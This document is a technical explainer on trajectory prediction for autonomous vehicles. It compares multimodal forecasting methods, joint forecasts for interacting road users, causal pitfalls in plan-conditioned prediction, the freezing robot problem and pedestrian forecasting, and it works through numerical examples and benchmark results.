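Suppose 70% of cars at a junction go straight and 30% turn left, and the predictor has six candidate paths. The cars going straight travel at many different speeds, so their endpoints are spread along the road and are split among five candidates, each with a probability of 14%. The turning cars end up close together, so one candidate covers them all with a probability of 30%. The turn is therefore the top-ranked path, although going straight is more than twice as likely. Each probability correctly gives the share of recordings nearest to that candidate, but using it in the planner as the probability of a manoeuvre is misleading. Poor calibration, a mismatch between predicted probabilities and real frequencies, is a wider problem that also has other causes.

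Wu and colleagues call this splitting "over-segmentation". It is especially harmful in predictors that produce 64 candidates and keep only a few. The researchers trained three existing predictors with 64 candidates and compared ways of reducing the 64 to five. Greedy selection keeps the five most probable. Merging combines nearby endpoints into groups and replaces each group with its probability-weighted average. Direct training produces only five candidates from the start. The table gives the endpoint error, in metres, of the closest of the five candidates for two of the predictors.

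| Method | Wayformer, nuScenes | Wayformer, Waymo | MTR, nuScenes | MTR, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 8.29 | 10.99 | 5.37 | 6.34 |
| Non-maximum suppression | 7.02 | 10.78 | 4.44 | 5.86 |
| Merging | 3.05 | 4.97 | 2.85 | 3.55 |
| Direct training | 2.98 | 3.71 | 2.94 | 3.39 |

Merging more than halved Wayformer's error without changing the original 64 paths, which suggests that they already included good paths with low probabilities. However, on Waymo's data, merging also raised Wayformer's miss rate to 76%, from 70% with greedy selection. A merged path is an average, so it can fall between two good candidates and be close to neither.

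Their other remedy corrects the probabilities and leaves the paths alone. It uses one step of expectation-maximisation, the classical way to fit a mixture of Gaussians. Each recording is shared among the candidates in proportion to how well they explain it:

wₖ = πₖ p(y | k) / Σⱼ πⱼ p(y | j)

Suppose two equally probable candidates end 1 m and 1.5 m from the actual endpoint, and each has a standard deviation of 2 m. Based on endpoints alone, their shares are 0.54 and 0.46, whereas winner-takes-all would assign 1 and 0. Wu and colleagues then retrained a small part of the network to predict these shares. With greedy selection, this cut Wayformer's endpoint error by 31% on nuScenes but by 6% on Waymo's data, where the miss rate again rose to 76%. When the number of modes is fixed, they recommend training the predictor to produce that number directly.

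### Predicting modes in sequence

Zhou, Hu and colleagues say winner-takes-all training causes mode collapse, while Wu and colleagues say it prevents collapse. Much of the disagreement is about terms. Zhou and colleagues use "collapse" to mean near-duplicate paths for the same manoeuvre, which overlaps with what Wu and colleagues call over-segmentation. The artificial junction results also show that true collapse can still happen when the candidates are free to move.

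In *Mode-as-Sequence*, the decoder produces modes in order, using attention to account for the earlier ones. If the first mode for the oncoming car goes straight, the second can cover the left turn instead of repeating the straight path. The original version, ModeSeq, runs the decoder once per mode. Parallel ModeSeq computes all the modes at once, with a mask that prevents each mode from using information from later ones.

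The training rule, "early-match-takes-all", corrects the earliest mode that falls within a set distance of the recorded path, even if a later one is closer. Suppose that distance is 2 m, the first mode ends 1.2 m from the recorded endpoint and the third ends 0.4 m from it. Winner-takes-all would correct the third, but the new rule corrects the first and trains the others to have low confidence. Over time, common futures move to the front of the sequence and later modes have to cover other futures. If no mode is within the set distance, the rule reverts to winner-takes-all. Between decoder layers, the software sorts the modes by confidence so the next layer starts with the most plausible ones.

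With the same encoder and ordinary winner-takes-all training, the sequential decoder raised mean average precision on Waymo's validation data from 0.405 to 0.409. The new rule raised it to 0.420 and cut the miss rate from 15.0% to 14.6%. But the endpoint error of the closest path grew from 1.15 m to 1.19 m, because the rule accepts any match that is close enough. Keeping winner-takes-all but no longer penalising the confidence of other modes that also match gave a mean average precision of 0.416, so the new rule adds little beyond this simpler change.

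### Diffusion and motion tokens

Diffusion models generate paths from random noise. During training, the software adds noise to recorded paths, and the network learns to estimate the clean path from the noisy one. To make a forecast, the model starts with pure noise and removes it a little at a time, guided by the encoded scene. Different starting noise can lead to different predicted paths.

Diffusion models usually train on squared error, but they avoid the averaging failure because they make a new estimate at each noise level. Suppose a noisy endpoint lies between the oncoming car's two real endpoints, 1 m from their midpoint toward (0, 30). If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 m, the probability that the clean endpoint is (0, 30) is only 52%, so the best estimate is close to the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 3 m, the probability is 94% and the best estimate is within 1.5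 m of (0, 30). As the model removes noise, a small early difference grows until the path clearly belongs to one mode.

*SMART* (2024) describes one such predictor, MotionDiffuser, which first compresses each path into fewer numbers to make the process more efficient.

SMART itself generates motion one token at a time, as a language model generates text. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, introduced a well-known version at Waymo. A token stands for a short movement, chosen from 13 values along each axis, which gives a vocabulary of 13² = 169. At two tokens a second, an eight-second path needs 16 of them. The zero token repeats the previous movement, so the oncoming car can continue straight at 10 m/s by repeating it. The probability of the whole path is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

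p(a₁, …, a_T | S) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, S)

S is the encoded scene and aₜ is the token at step t. At the junction, the network can give high probability to both the "as before" token and one that bends left, without averaging them. Once it samples a token that bends left, the later tokens depend on that choice and continue the turn. The same process can forecast several road users jointly.

Seff and colleagues sampled up to 512 paths from each of up to eight trained copies of the network, then clustered them into six modes with probabilities. This approach needs no anchors or winner-takes-all training. In theory, small errors can build up, because the model learns to predict each token from recorded ones but must forecast from tokens it generated itself. Seff and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but still got strong results.

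### Keeping paths on the road

The mixture formula allows a predicted path to cross a kerb. The problem is worst for less likely modes, because training concentrates on the path that best matches the recording. To address this, *LAMP* (Han, Jung and colleagues, 2026) replaces MTR's intention points with 64 "motion primitives", which are typical path shapes that a separate network learns from recorded driving. For example, a left turn at walking pace and one at 30 km/h can have different primitives.

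A selector then keeps the 16 primitives that best fit the lanes the road user can reach. It is trained on target probabilities proportional to e^(−d), where d is the distance in metres from the primitive's endpoint to the nearest reachable lane. An endpoint on a reachable lane has about 148 times the target probability of one 5 m away. The decoder refines the 16 paths, and non-maximum suppression reduces them to six.

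On Argoverse 2, 77.4% of LAMP's paths satisfied a check on lane connections and traffic rules, compared with 66.5% for MTR. Without the selector, 71.3% passed, so the primitives account for a little under half of the gain. The endpoints of LAMP's passing paths were also farther apart, averaging 12.6 m compared with 7.8 m for MTR. But the endpoint error of LAMP's closest path was 1.79 m, compared with 1.67 m for MTR and 1.49 m for the best of the other predictors tested.

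Han and colleagues also tried using the map when generating the primitives. This raised the share of acceptable paths to 79.4% but cut the average distance between their endpoints to 8.1 m, because most of the primitives converged on ordinary lane-following.

ProMo-CoOp, which Li, Balaci and colleagues (2026) present in *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization*, builds its forecasts from recorded paths. It first rotates and shifts the recordings into a common frame, sorts them into clusters with k-means, and fits a Gaussian to each cluster. It can then calculate the probability p(k | i) that recording i belongs to mode k. For each mode it chooses a weight wᵢ for every recording to minimise

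Σₜ εₜ + Σᵢ wᵢ / (p(k | i) + δ)

The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The forecast is the weighted average of the recordings, and εₜ measures how far that average is from the road user's observed track. The small constant δ prevents division by zero. The penalty per unit of weight is about 1.1 for a recording with a 0.9 probability of belonging to the mode, and about 100 for one with a probability of 0.01.

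A weighted average of paths cannot exceed the highest speed or acceleration among them, which rules out some impossible motion, but it can still leave the road. Averaging a straight path and a left turn equally gives the averaged path to (10, 22.5), and only the penalty for using recordings from another mode discourages that mix. When Li and colleagues removed this penalty, the endpoint error of the closest path rose from 0.65 m to 1.46 m.

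Their test used vehicles on autopilot in one town of the CARLA driving simulator, with two seconds of history and a four-second forecast. The closest of ProMo-CoOp's 12 paths had a mean squared error of 0.36 m², compared with 0.50 m² for PRECOG, a generative model from 2019, and 0.79 m² for flow matching, a method related to diffusion. ProMo-CoOp used only positions, but simulated autopilots are much more regular than human drivers. Li and colleagues also tried adding rules about each mode's typical motion. The error fell to 0.20 m² when they supplied the rules the vehicle would satisfy, but rose to 0.48 m² when they had to predict those rules from the track.

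### Rare futures and computing time

Methods that keep paths realistic can exclude the rare futures that matter most for safety. TNT assumes that vehicles stay close to lane centrelines, so it may have no suitable endpoint for a car that swerves onto the pavement. LAMP's selector can discard the right primitive for a driver who turns the wrong way into a one-way street. LAMP's higher score for following traffic rules would be a disadvantage in that case. Li and colleagues acknowledge that ProMo-CoOp may poorly represent behaviour that differs greatly from the recordings.

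Diffusion and token models are less restricted, but they have to draw enough samples. If a dangerous turn has a probability of 2%, there is a 52% chance that none of 32 samples will contain it. With 512 samples, that chance falls to about 0.003%, but the turn may still disappear when the software reduces the samples to six modes. A higher ranking score does not guarantee better coverage. On Waymo's test data, a combination of several ModeSeq models ranked its paths better than MotionLM had a year earlier, but its miss rate was 12.0%, compared with 10.6% for MotionLM. ModeSeq's miss rate was much higher for cyclists (17.1%) than for vehicles (11.3%) or pedestrians (7.8%).

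Anchor and query decoders are usually the fastest because they output all their paths in one pass. With its selector and primitives, LAMP took 36.5 ms per scene, only slightly longer than the 33.8 ms MTR took on the same graphics card. Diffusion needs a pass for each round of noise removal, and Zhou and colleagues consider it less suitable for real-time use in a car. MotionLM needs 16 steps in sequence for an eight-second forecast, although it can generate many samples in parallel. Seff and colleagues suggest training a smaller, faster network to imitate it. ProMo-CoOp solves a separate optimisation problem for each of its 12 modes. Each problem has a weight for every recording, and the training set contains 60,701 scenes.

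ModeSeq produces modes one after another. It took 143 ms to produce six, about twice as long as QCNet's encoder and decoder together, and 86 ms to produce three. Zhou and colleagues point out that many commercial systems pass no more than three modes to the planner. But on Waymo's validation data, the three-mode version had a miss rate of 19.7%, compared with 12.1% for the six-mode version.

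## How are forecasts for interacting road users kept consistent?

Road users react to each other, so separate forecasts can each be reasonable and still contradict one another. Suppose cars A and B reach a four-way stop at the same moment and their paths cross, while the ego vehicle approaches on a third road. Each car has a 50% chance of going first. A marginal forecast covers one road user alone, so A and B each get a forecast of 50%. Multiplying the two gives each of the four combinations a probability of 25%. The last column of the table gives illustrative numbers for a more realistic joint forecast, which covers both cars together.

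| Car A | Car B | Marginals multiplied | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes | Waits | 25% | 49% |
| Waits | Goes | 25% | 49% |
| Goes | Goes | 25% | 1% |
| Waits | Waits | 25% | 1% |

Drivers who can see each other almost never pull out together. But both columns give each car a 50% chance of going, so even perfect marginal forecasts cannot be used to tell which column is right. A planner that uses the multiplied figures may brake for a very unlikely crash, or expect a gap on the assumption that both cars will wait. Ettinger and colleagues say that merges and unprotected turns, where no signal stops the conflicting traffic, need joint forecasts.

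Seff and colleagues trained two versions of MotionLM, their token-based predictor: a joint version, in which two road users' predicted movements could influence each other, and a marginal version, in which they could not. The predicted paths overlapped, which would mean a collision, in 2.92% of cases for the joint version and 4.04% for the marginal version.

### Scoring combinations of paths

A simple way to build a joint forecast is to score every combination of marginal paths, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With six paths per road user, two road users have 36 combinations, five have 7,776 and ten have about 60 million. *SSL-Interactions* also notes that computation can grow exponentially with the number of road users and become impractical in real time.

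JFP, a Waymo predictor from 2022, limits this growth by scoring pairs. As Seff and colleagues describe it, JFP first produces a small set of paths for each road user, then learns a score for each pair of paths. In general form, the joint probability is

p(y₁, …, y_N) ∝ ∏ᵢ φ(yᵢ) ∏ᵢ﹤ⱼ ψ(yᵢ, yⱼ)

where φ scores a single path and ψ scores how well two paths fit together. At the four-way stop, let ψ be 1 when one car goes and the other waits, and 0.02 otherwise. The four products are then 0.25, 0.25, 0.005 and 0.005, and dividing by their total of 0.51 gives the joint forecast in the table. Ten road users have 45 pairs, so there are only 1,620 pair scores to compute. An algorithm called belief propagation combines them without listing all 60 million combinations.

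The weakness is that pair scoring can only choose among paths the marginal predictor has already proposed. If A would roll forward and then brake gently for B, but the predictor didn't propose that path, scoring can't add it.

### Predicting who yields

M2I, also from 2022, first predicts which of two road users will influence the other. It forecasts the "influencer" alone, then forecasts the "reactor" given each of the influencer's possible paths:

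p(Y_I, Y_R | X) = p(Y_I | X) · p(Y_R | X, Y_I)

If A is the influencer, it is equally likely to go or wait. If B goes 2% of the time when A goes and 98% of the time when A waits, multiplying A's probabilities by B's again gives the joint forecast. In probability theory, this product is exact whichever car is treated as the influencer. The labels are useful because a driver who yields is easier to forecast once the other car's path is known.

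M2I has to predict the labels too, and *SSL-Interactions* (2024) warns that this step may add noise and scale poorly to larger groups. *FJMP* (2022) extends the idea to many road users with a graph of arrows from influencers to reactors. In its left-turn examples from Argoverse 2, the graph correctly shows the passing car influencing the turning one, while a comparison model without the graph predicted overly cautious turns. In other examples, the graph was right but the influencer's predicted path was wrong, which made the reactor's forecast wrong too. The graph also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly show two drivers edging forward while each watches the other.

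Two designs from 2026 relax these requirements. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) conditions on a rough path, such as a generic left turn inferred from a car's indicator, instead of a precise one. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Trajectory Prediction with Explicit Planning and Reaction Decomposition*, treat anticipation and reaction as successive stages of the same road user's behaviour. Their model builds a reference path based on what others are expected to do, then adds local adjustments for reactions.

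### Forecasting the whole scene

A decoder can also output whole-scene modes, each with one path for every road user and a single probability. Scene Transformer, an earlier Waymo predictor, works this way. At the four-way stop, A would go and B would wait in one mode, and the reverse would happen in another. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trains such a decoder with a winner-takes-all rule that picks one mode for all the road users together. If the rule picked the closest mode separately for each road user, A's path might come from one mode and B's from another, and the modes would no longer describe consistent scenes.

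This keeps the output small, since ten road users and six modes need only 60 paths. However, six modes cannot cover every combination in a busy scene. Three separate pairs of cars, each deciding who goes first, already have eight likely outcomes.

MotionLM generates all the road users' motion together, one half-second step at a time:

p(A₁, …, A_T | S) = ∏ₜ ∏ₙ p(aₜⁿ | A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, S)

Here aₜⁿ is road user n's movement at step t, and Aₜ is the set of all their movements at that step. Within a step, the road users choose independently, so both cars at the four-way stop may start to move in the same half second. At the next step, each car's choice depends on the other's movement, and one can brake. Seff and colleagues justify the half-second step by human reaction times, since a driver needs at least 500 ms to release the accelerator when the car ahead brakes. Letting the road users respond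 to each other more often generally improved accuracy and reduced overlaps.

Two road users and 16 steps give a sequence of 32 tokens, which MotionLM processes once from each road user's point of view. The number of attention scores therefore grows with the cube of the number of road users. Ten road users require 125 times as many scores as two, which takes much more computation, but this growth is far slower than exponential.

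### Results on interactive benchmarks

The table shows results from Seff and colleagues (2023) on Waymo's interactive test, in which a predictor outputs six joint forecasts for two road users. MTR multiplies the marginal probabilities it predicts for each road user.

| Predictor | Method | Mean average precision | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene Transformer | Whole-scene modes | 0.119 | 49.4% |
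| M2I | Influencer and reactor | 0.124 | 55.4% |
| MTR | Multiplied marginals | 0.204 | 44.1% |
| JFP | Pair scores | 0.205 | 42.3% |
| MotionLM | Step by step | 0.218 | 41.2% |

MTR scored close to JFP and far ahead of M2I, so a strong marginal predictor can outscore a weaker joint one on this test. Overlap rates separate the methods differently, at 4.3% for Scene Transformer, 2.7% for JFP and 2.6% for MotionLM. Miss rates are high partly because six forecasts have to cover the combined options of two road users, whom the organisers chose because they interact.

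Zhou, Hu and colleagues won the 2025 edition of this challenge with *Mode-as-Sequence*. Other researchers have developed the step-by-step approach for Waymo's Sim Agents benchmark, in which a model generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds, each with two to eight road users, including the ego vehicle. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of giving these models information about relative positions. On a sample of validation scenes, the collision rate was 14.6% with no position encoding and 15.0% with an encoding based on each road user's own frame. Also keeping the road users and map in shared coordinates reduced the collision rate to 13.9%, and the rate of leaving the road from 19.8% to 17.5%. These results cannot be compared directly with MotionLM's 2.6% because the task differs too much from the two-road-user test, but collisions remain common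 even when every road user can respond to the others at each step.

Wang and colleagues also suggest generating several futures and choosing the safest. This is sensible for choosing the ego vehicle's own path, but it would be risky for forecasting other people because it would discard the rare case in which both cars pull out. Joint training on ordinary traffic has a milder form of the same problem, since the recordings contain very few collisions.

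### Forecasts that depend on the car's own plan

If the ego vehicle is one of the two cars at the stop, its actions affect what the other driver does. The predictor can therefore take the ego vehicle's plan P as another input and estimate p(Y | X, M, P).

Huang and colleagues generate about 10 to 30 candidate plans with different speeds and lanes. Their network predicts how up to ten nearby road users would move under each plan, and a scoring step weighs progress, comfort and predicted collisions. In one example at a junction without signals, the network predicts that the other car will go first if the autonomous vehicle plans to stop. A predictor that ignored the plan would give the same forecast for every candidate. The planner might then wait for a driver who would have let it in, or fail to account for a lane change forcing someone to brake.

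When Huang and colleagues gave the network the path that the ego vehicle actually took, the prediction error fell by about 10%. Supplying the path only at the final decoding stage made the forecasts worse than leaving it out. The 10% gain does not show that the network correctly predicts how other drivers react to the ego vehicle, because the recorded path also contains clues about what those drivers were doing. For example, if the ego vehicle moves off from a queue, the car in front has usually just moved.

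Seff and colleagues tested how much such clues matter. MotionLM's score for ranking forecasts rose by 3.7% when it received the other road user's path only up to the current step, and by 8.2% when it received the entire future path. They attribute much of the extra gain to forecasts that would make no sense as reactions. For example, if the ego vehicle is stopped behind another car and considers driving forward, a predictor that has the whole plan may forecast that the car in front will move too, because the two cars usually move together in recordings. The ego vehicle would then drive into the car in front.

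*Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) sets a condition called causal consistency to prevent this. The forecast up to a given stage may not depend on any part of the plan after that stage. If two plans differ only after the first two seconds, the forecasts for those two seconds must be identical.

### Observing an action and taking it

Causal consistency does not remove the risk that the ego vehicle will expect others to yield because it intends to go. Suppose 30% of oncoming drivers are willing to let a left-turning car through. Human drivers often notice a nod or a wave, so they turn in front of 90% of the willing drivers and only 5% of the others. Among recorded turns, the share made in front of a willing driver is

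0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 89%

A predictor trained on these recordings without data on the nods and waves would learn that 89% of oncoming drivers yield when a car turns. If the ego vehicle turns without checking for those signals, only 30% of the oncoming drivers it meets are willing to yield. Turning does not change what an oncoming driver had already decided, although some of the unwilling drivers may brake hard to avoid a crash.

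*Shaking the foundations* (2021), which analyses this error in sequence models generally, calls it self-delusion. The first figure is p(O | A), the probability of outcome O after observing action A. The second is p(O | do(A)), the probability after intervening to carry out A. With θ as the hidden factor, here the driver's willingness, the second is

p(O | do(A)) = Σ_θ p(θ) · p(O | A, θ)

The sum uses the ordinary frequency of willing drivers, 30%, instead of their frequency among recorded turns. If the predictor can observe θ, the two probabilities are the same, so inputs that reveal willingness, such as the oncoming car slowing down, reduce the error. Generating motion step by step does not eliminate the error, because the model can wrongly treat the ego vehicle's first movement into the turn as evidence that the other driver is yielding. Seff and colleagues therefore do not claim that MotionLM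 learns causal relationships.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that recordings cannot show exactly how people in a particular scene would have reacted to a different plan. They argue that a network can learn these reactions from similar scenes in which drivers made other choices. More scenes add variety, but the 89% figure would stay the same if drivers in all of them responded to signals missing from the data.

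### The freezing robot problem

The opposite assumption, that other people will not react to the ego vehicle, can leave the vehicle unable to move. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the "freezing robot problem" in 2010. Suppose two pedestrians are 6 m apart and each one's forecast position is uncertain by 2.5 m. The clear space between them may then shrink to 1 m, too narrow for a car. With more people, the uncertain areas cover every route, and the planner stops or makes a needless detour.

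Better forecasts of each person help only up to a point. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, considers a robot that knows everyone's future path exactly but treats those paths as fixed. As more people enter the same area, their paths leave less free space, so even the best route gets worse. A row of people walking shoulder to shoulder can block the robot completely, although they would move apart for another pedestrian.

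His remedy is to include the robot in the joint forecast. The model multiplies the separate path probabilities by a factor for every pair at every time step,

1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two positions coincide, 0.40 at distance h and 0.87 at 2h. The most probable joint forecast therefore has people and robot each moving aside a little, and the robot follows its own part of that forecast.

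Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, compared robot planners in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, collecting 488 runs. An operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was managing to avoid the other. This happened in 63% of 126 runs with a planner that ignored cooperation between people and the robot, and in 19% of 108 runs with one that accounted for it. Under the planner that ignored cooperation, the robot also often crept along the walls. A third planner, which slowed or stopped for people, was always safe but made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre. The operator walked within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected the crowd's behaviour.

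The danger is that people may not cooperate. Trautman rejects a model in which everyone gives way to the robot's chosen path, calling the resulting robot "overaggressive and potentially dangerous". In his joint model, evidence that someone is not moving aside gradually outweighs the expectation that they will. *Frozone* (2020) tries to reduce freezing in moderately dense crowds without assuming any cooperation, but acknowledges that avoiding freezing completely is difficult in denser crowds.

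The cafeteria robot had time to wait for such evidence because it could stop from full speed in half a second. A car at 40 mph takes far longer to stop, so it has to detect much earlier that someone is not yielding.

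## How are pedestrians forecast, including those still hidden from view?

Pedestrians can change course with less warning than vehicles. A driver has to slow down for a turn and usually keeps to a lane, while a pedestrian can stop, turn or set off within a single step. Many people cross outside crosswalks, and some turn back halfway. Forecasts for pedestrians are off by fewer metres than forecasts for cars because people move more slowly, but an error of one metre can place a person on the kerb when they will actually be in the lane.

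People also walk in groups. If a child runs across a road, a parent may follow, and two friends who are talking will probably stop together. Rudenko and colleagues give predictors that account for groups their own category, because members of a group move differently from strangers who are close together.

### The social force model

Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár treated pedestrians as particles that respond to forces in *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics* (1995). *Impact of Impulse Stops on Pedestrian Flow* (2015) gives the equation as

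dvᵢ/dt = (v_d eᵢ − vᵢ)/τ + Σⱼ fᵢⱼ + Σ_B f_iB

Here vᵢ is the velocity of pedestrian i, v_d is their preferred walking speed, and eᵢ is the direction of their destination. The relaxation time τ sets how quickly they return to that speed and direction. Each fᵢⱼ is a push away from another pedestrian j, and each f_iB is a push away from a wall or other obstacle B.

*Investigation of Pedestrian Dynamics in Circle Antipode Experiments* (2018) uses a relaxation time of 0.5 s, so a person standing still who wants to walk at 1.4 m/s starts with an acceleration of 2.8 m/s². They reach 0.9 m/s after half a second and 1.2 m/s after one second. If someone coming the other way then pushes back with a steady 1 m/s², the walker settles at 0.9 m/s, where the push cancels the walker's own acceleration. A sideways push of 0.5 m/s² makes the walker drift aside at up to 0.25 m/s.

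The pushes grow as people get closer. In the original model, they are stronger in front of a moving person than beside them, and people respond less to what is behind them. To make a forecast, the software calculates all the forces, moves everyone forward by a fraction of a second, and repeats. This forecasts everyone's paths together, with people making room for each other.

The model requires each person's destination as an input, but this is often what has to be predicted. For someone standing at a kerb, the forecast depends almost entirely on whether the desired direction eᵢ points across the road or along the pavement. Rudenko and colleagues describe "planning-based" predictors, which estimate a person's likely goals and compute a path to each. Repulsion alone would push apart people walking together, such as a parent and child, so Helbing and Molnár included attraction as well.

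### Neural networks for crowds

Social LSTM (2016) learns from recordings how people affect each other, instead of using fixed forces. An LSTM is a network that processes a track one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it. Social LSTM lays a grid around each pedestrian, collects the summaries of the neighbours in each cell and uses them in the next step of the forecast.

Social GAN, from 2018, generates several possible paths for pedestrians. One network produces paths from their past tracks and random numbers. A second network learns to tell these paths from recorded ones, while the first learns to make them harder to tell apart. The model can also use information about people outside a fixed grid around each pedestrian.

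Trajectron++, the 2020 network compared earlier with Kalman filters, connects nearby road users in a graph and can also use a map. It uses different motion models for pedestrians and vehicles, so its forecasts allow pedestrians, but not cars, to move directly sideways.

### Why constant velocity did so well

*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* compared the simplest forecast with several neural networks on ETH and UCY, two datasets with 1,950 pedestrians in five places, including university campuses and pedestrian zones. Each predictor used 3.2 seconds of movement to forecast the next 4.8 seconds. The researchers trained the networks on four places and tested them on the fifth.

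| Predictor | Paths per person | Average error (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| RED | 1 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| SR-LSTM | 1 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| Basic LSTM | 1 | 0.99 | 2.08 |
| Constant velocity, varied directions | 20 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Social GAN | 20 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| SoPhie | 20 | 0.54 | 1.15 |

When each model predicted 20 paths, only the one closest to the pedestrian's actual path counted. The constant-velocity version produced its paths by varying the walking direction at random, with a standard deviation of 25°. It beat Social GAN on average across the five places, although Social GAN was more accurate in three of them.

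The researchers' main explanation is that the networks learned the layout of the places they trained on. In the recordings from one place, Hotel, most people walk up or down the image, while in the other recordings most walk across it. Even without a map, the networks could learn which directions were common. At Hotel, the basic LSTM had an average error of 2.91 m, compared with 0.27 m for constant velocity. Many later encoders use coordinates centred on each road user and rotated to match their heading, which should reduce this problem.

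The researchers also found that removing the older part of a person's track did not worsen a network's forecasts. Interactions between pedestrians seldom changed their paths much, and the networks could not predict those changes well. The version of Social GAN in the table, the best its developers had released, did not use information about neighbours.

These results are less informative about the hardest cases for a car, because people crossing a campus mostly keep walking, whereas a car often has to predict whether someone will stop at the kerb.

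In *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction*, Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues (2025) write that learned models have nearly replaced physics-based ones and are more accurate. They reviewed 155 papers from 2020 to 2024 that used ETH/UCY, but left out papers focused on autonomous driving. They also warn that predictors without information about the surroundings transfer poorly to new places, which fits the results at Hotel. Some robotics researchers still use the simple method, as in *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026), where a robot's planner assumes constant velocity for people walking in straight lines.

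### A test with a real car's sensor data

Zabolotnii, Muhammad and Muhammad (2024), in *Pedestrian motion prediction evaluation for urban autonomous driving*, tested four neural predictors on recordings from a car in Tartu, Estonia. They chose 18 recordings from the busy city centre, 4 hours and 15 minutes in total, and played the raw sensor data through a complete set of driving software. The tracks given to the predictors therefore contained the errors that a real detector and tracker make. The predictors had to update their forecasts every 0.4 seconds on a laptop with a consumer graphics card.

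The table gives the average error in metres over 4.8 seconds, counting only the closest path.

| Predictor | 1 path | 5 paths | 10 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1.61 | – | – |
| PECNet | 1.75 | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| SGNet | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| GATraj | 1.87 | 1.13 | 0.92 |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 | 1.91 | Too slow |

No network beat constant velocity when each gave a single path. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PECNet and SGNet, which don't rank their paths, so the researchers picked one at random. All four networks were also trained on older datasets, because the Tartu tracks contained too many errors for training. MUSE-VAE was the only one that used a map, and it did worst, probably because what it had learned from other maps did not carry over to Tartu.

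GATraj was clearly ahead with five or ten paths, but nobody knows in advance which path will be closest. Zabolotnii and colleagues point out that extra paths can also make the planner brake unnecessarily, if one unlikely path takes a person from the pavement into the road.

Constant-velocity forecasts had an average error about four times as large in Tartu as on ETH/UCY. The two tests average their errors differently, but much of the gap probably comes from the detector and tracker, because small errors in position cause large errors in velocity.

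Zabolotnii and colleagues also shortened the tracks, because the car often detected people only when they were already close. When the models received two past positions instead of eight, GATraj's error with five predicted paths rose from 1.13 m to 1.28 m, while SGNet's rose from 1.39 m to 2.19 m. GATraj would therefore lose much less accuracy than SGNet for someone who has just stepped out from behind a van. The researchers suggest that future predictors should use more than past positions.

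### Crossing intention

A person's body can show that they are about to cross before their position changes. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* describes how Baxter and colleagues extended a Kalman filter with an estimate of where a person will walk, based on where they are looking. Rudenko and colleagues list other predictors that use head direction or full-body pose. One of these, by Kooij and colleagues, combines several motion models and accounts for whether the pedestrian is aware of the car.

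Suppose 10% of the people standing at a certain kerb are about to cross. Of those, 80% turn their heads towards the traffic, compared with 30% of those who will stay. After a head turn, the probability of crossing is

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 23%

Suppose the person also shifts their weight onto their front foot, as 60% of people about to cross do but only 5% of the others. If the two signs are independent within each group, the probability that the person will cross rises to 78%. A weight shift is much stronger evidence than a glance, but it comes later and leaves the car less time to slow down.

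A glance is also ambiguous, because someone who looks at the car may be about to cross or may have decided to wait for it to pass. Someone looking at a phone may not know the car is there. Posture and gait are harder to measure than position, especially at night or when a parked car hides the person's legs.

Much of the research on crossing uses JAAD and PIE, two datasets of dashboard-camera video that focus on pedestrian behaviour. *Social-aware trajectory prediction using goal-directed attention networks with egocentric vision* (2025) tests SGANet on both, a network that forecasts the corners of a box around each road user in the image. Its inputs include the car's own motion, because a pedestrian's box moves across the image when the car turns and grows when the car approaches. SGANet outperformed earlier models on JAAD, PIE and TITAN, a dataset with more kinds of road user, when forecasting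 up to seven seconds ahead.

This result is about where the box will be, not whether the person will cross. A network can forecast boxes accurately on average and still miss the moment when someone steps off the kerb. The planner also needs positions in metres. With a camera focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 m tall who is 20 m away appears 85 pixels tall. If the box is 4 pixels too short, a distance estimated from its height will be off by about 1 m.

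### People the car cannot see yet

A person hidden behind a parked van has no track, so none of these predictors can forecast their path. But the car can work out which areas its sensors cannot reach, and its planner can allow for a possible person at the edge of each one.

Suppose the car is about to pass a row of parked vehicles, with a gap of g metres between them and the side of its path. A person who steps out at speed u takes g/u seconds to cross that gap. If the car can stop within that time, it will be stationary before anyone enters its path, wherever along the row they appear. With a delay of t_d before the brakes act and a braking rate of a, stopping takes t_d + v/a seconds, so the highest safe speed is

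v = a(g/u − t_d)

For a gap of 1.5 m, a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, a delay of half a second and braking at 7 m/s², the limit is 4 m/s, or 9 mph. If the car moves over to leave a gap of 2 m, the limit rises to 6.5 m/s, or 15 mph. If a child runs out at 3 m/s across the 1.5 m gap, the limit is zero.

A car that always prepared for a child to run out could not drive past parked vehicles at all, which is another form of the freezing robot problem. The planner therefore has to consider how likely it is that someone will appear, and how badly a collision at each speed would hurt them. Children on the pavement, an open car door or a school nearby all make someone more likely to appear. Slowing down often adds little time to the trip. Going from 17 mph to 10 mph along a 30 m row of vehicles adds less than three seconds, and reduces the stopping distance, including the delay before braking, from about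 8 m to under 4 m.

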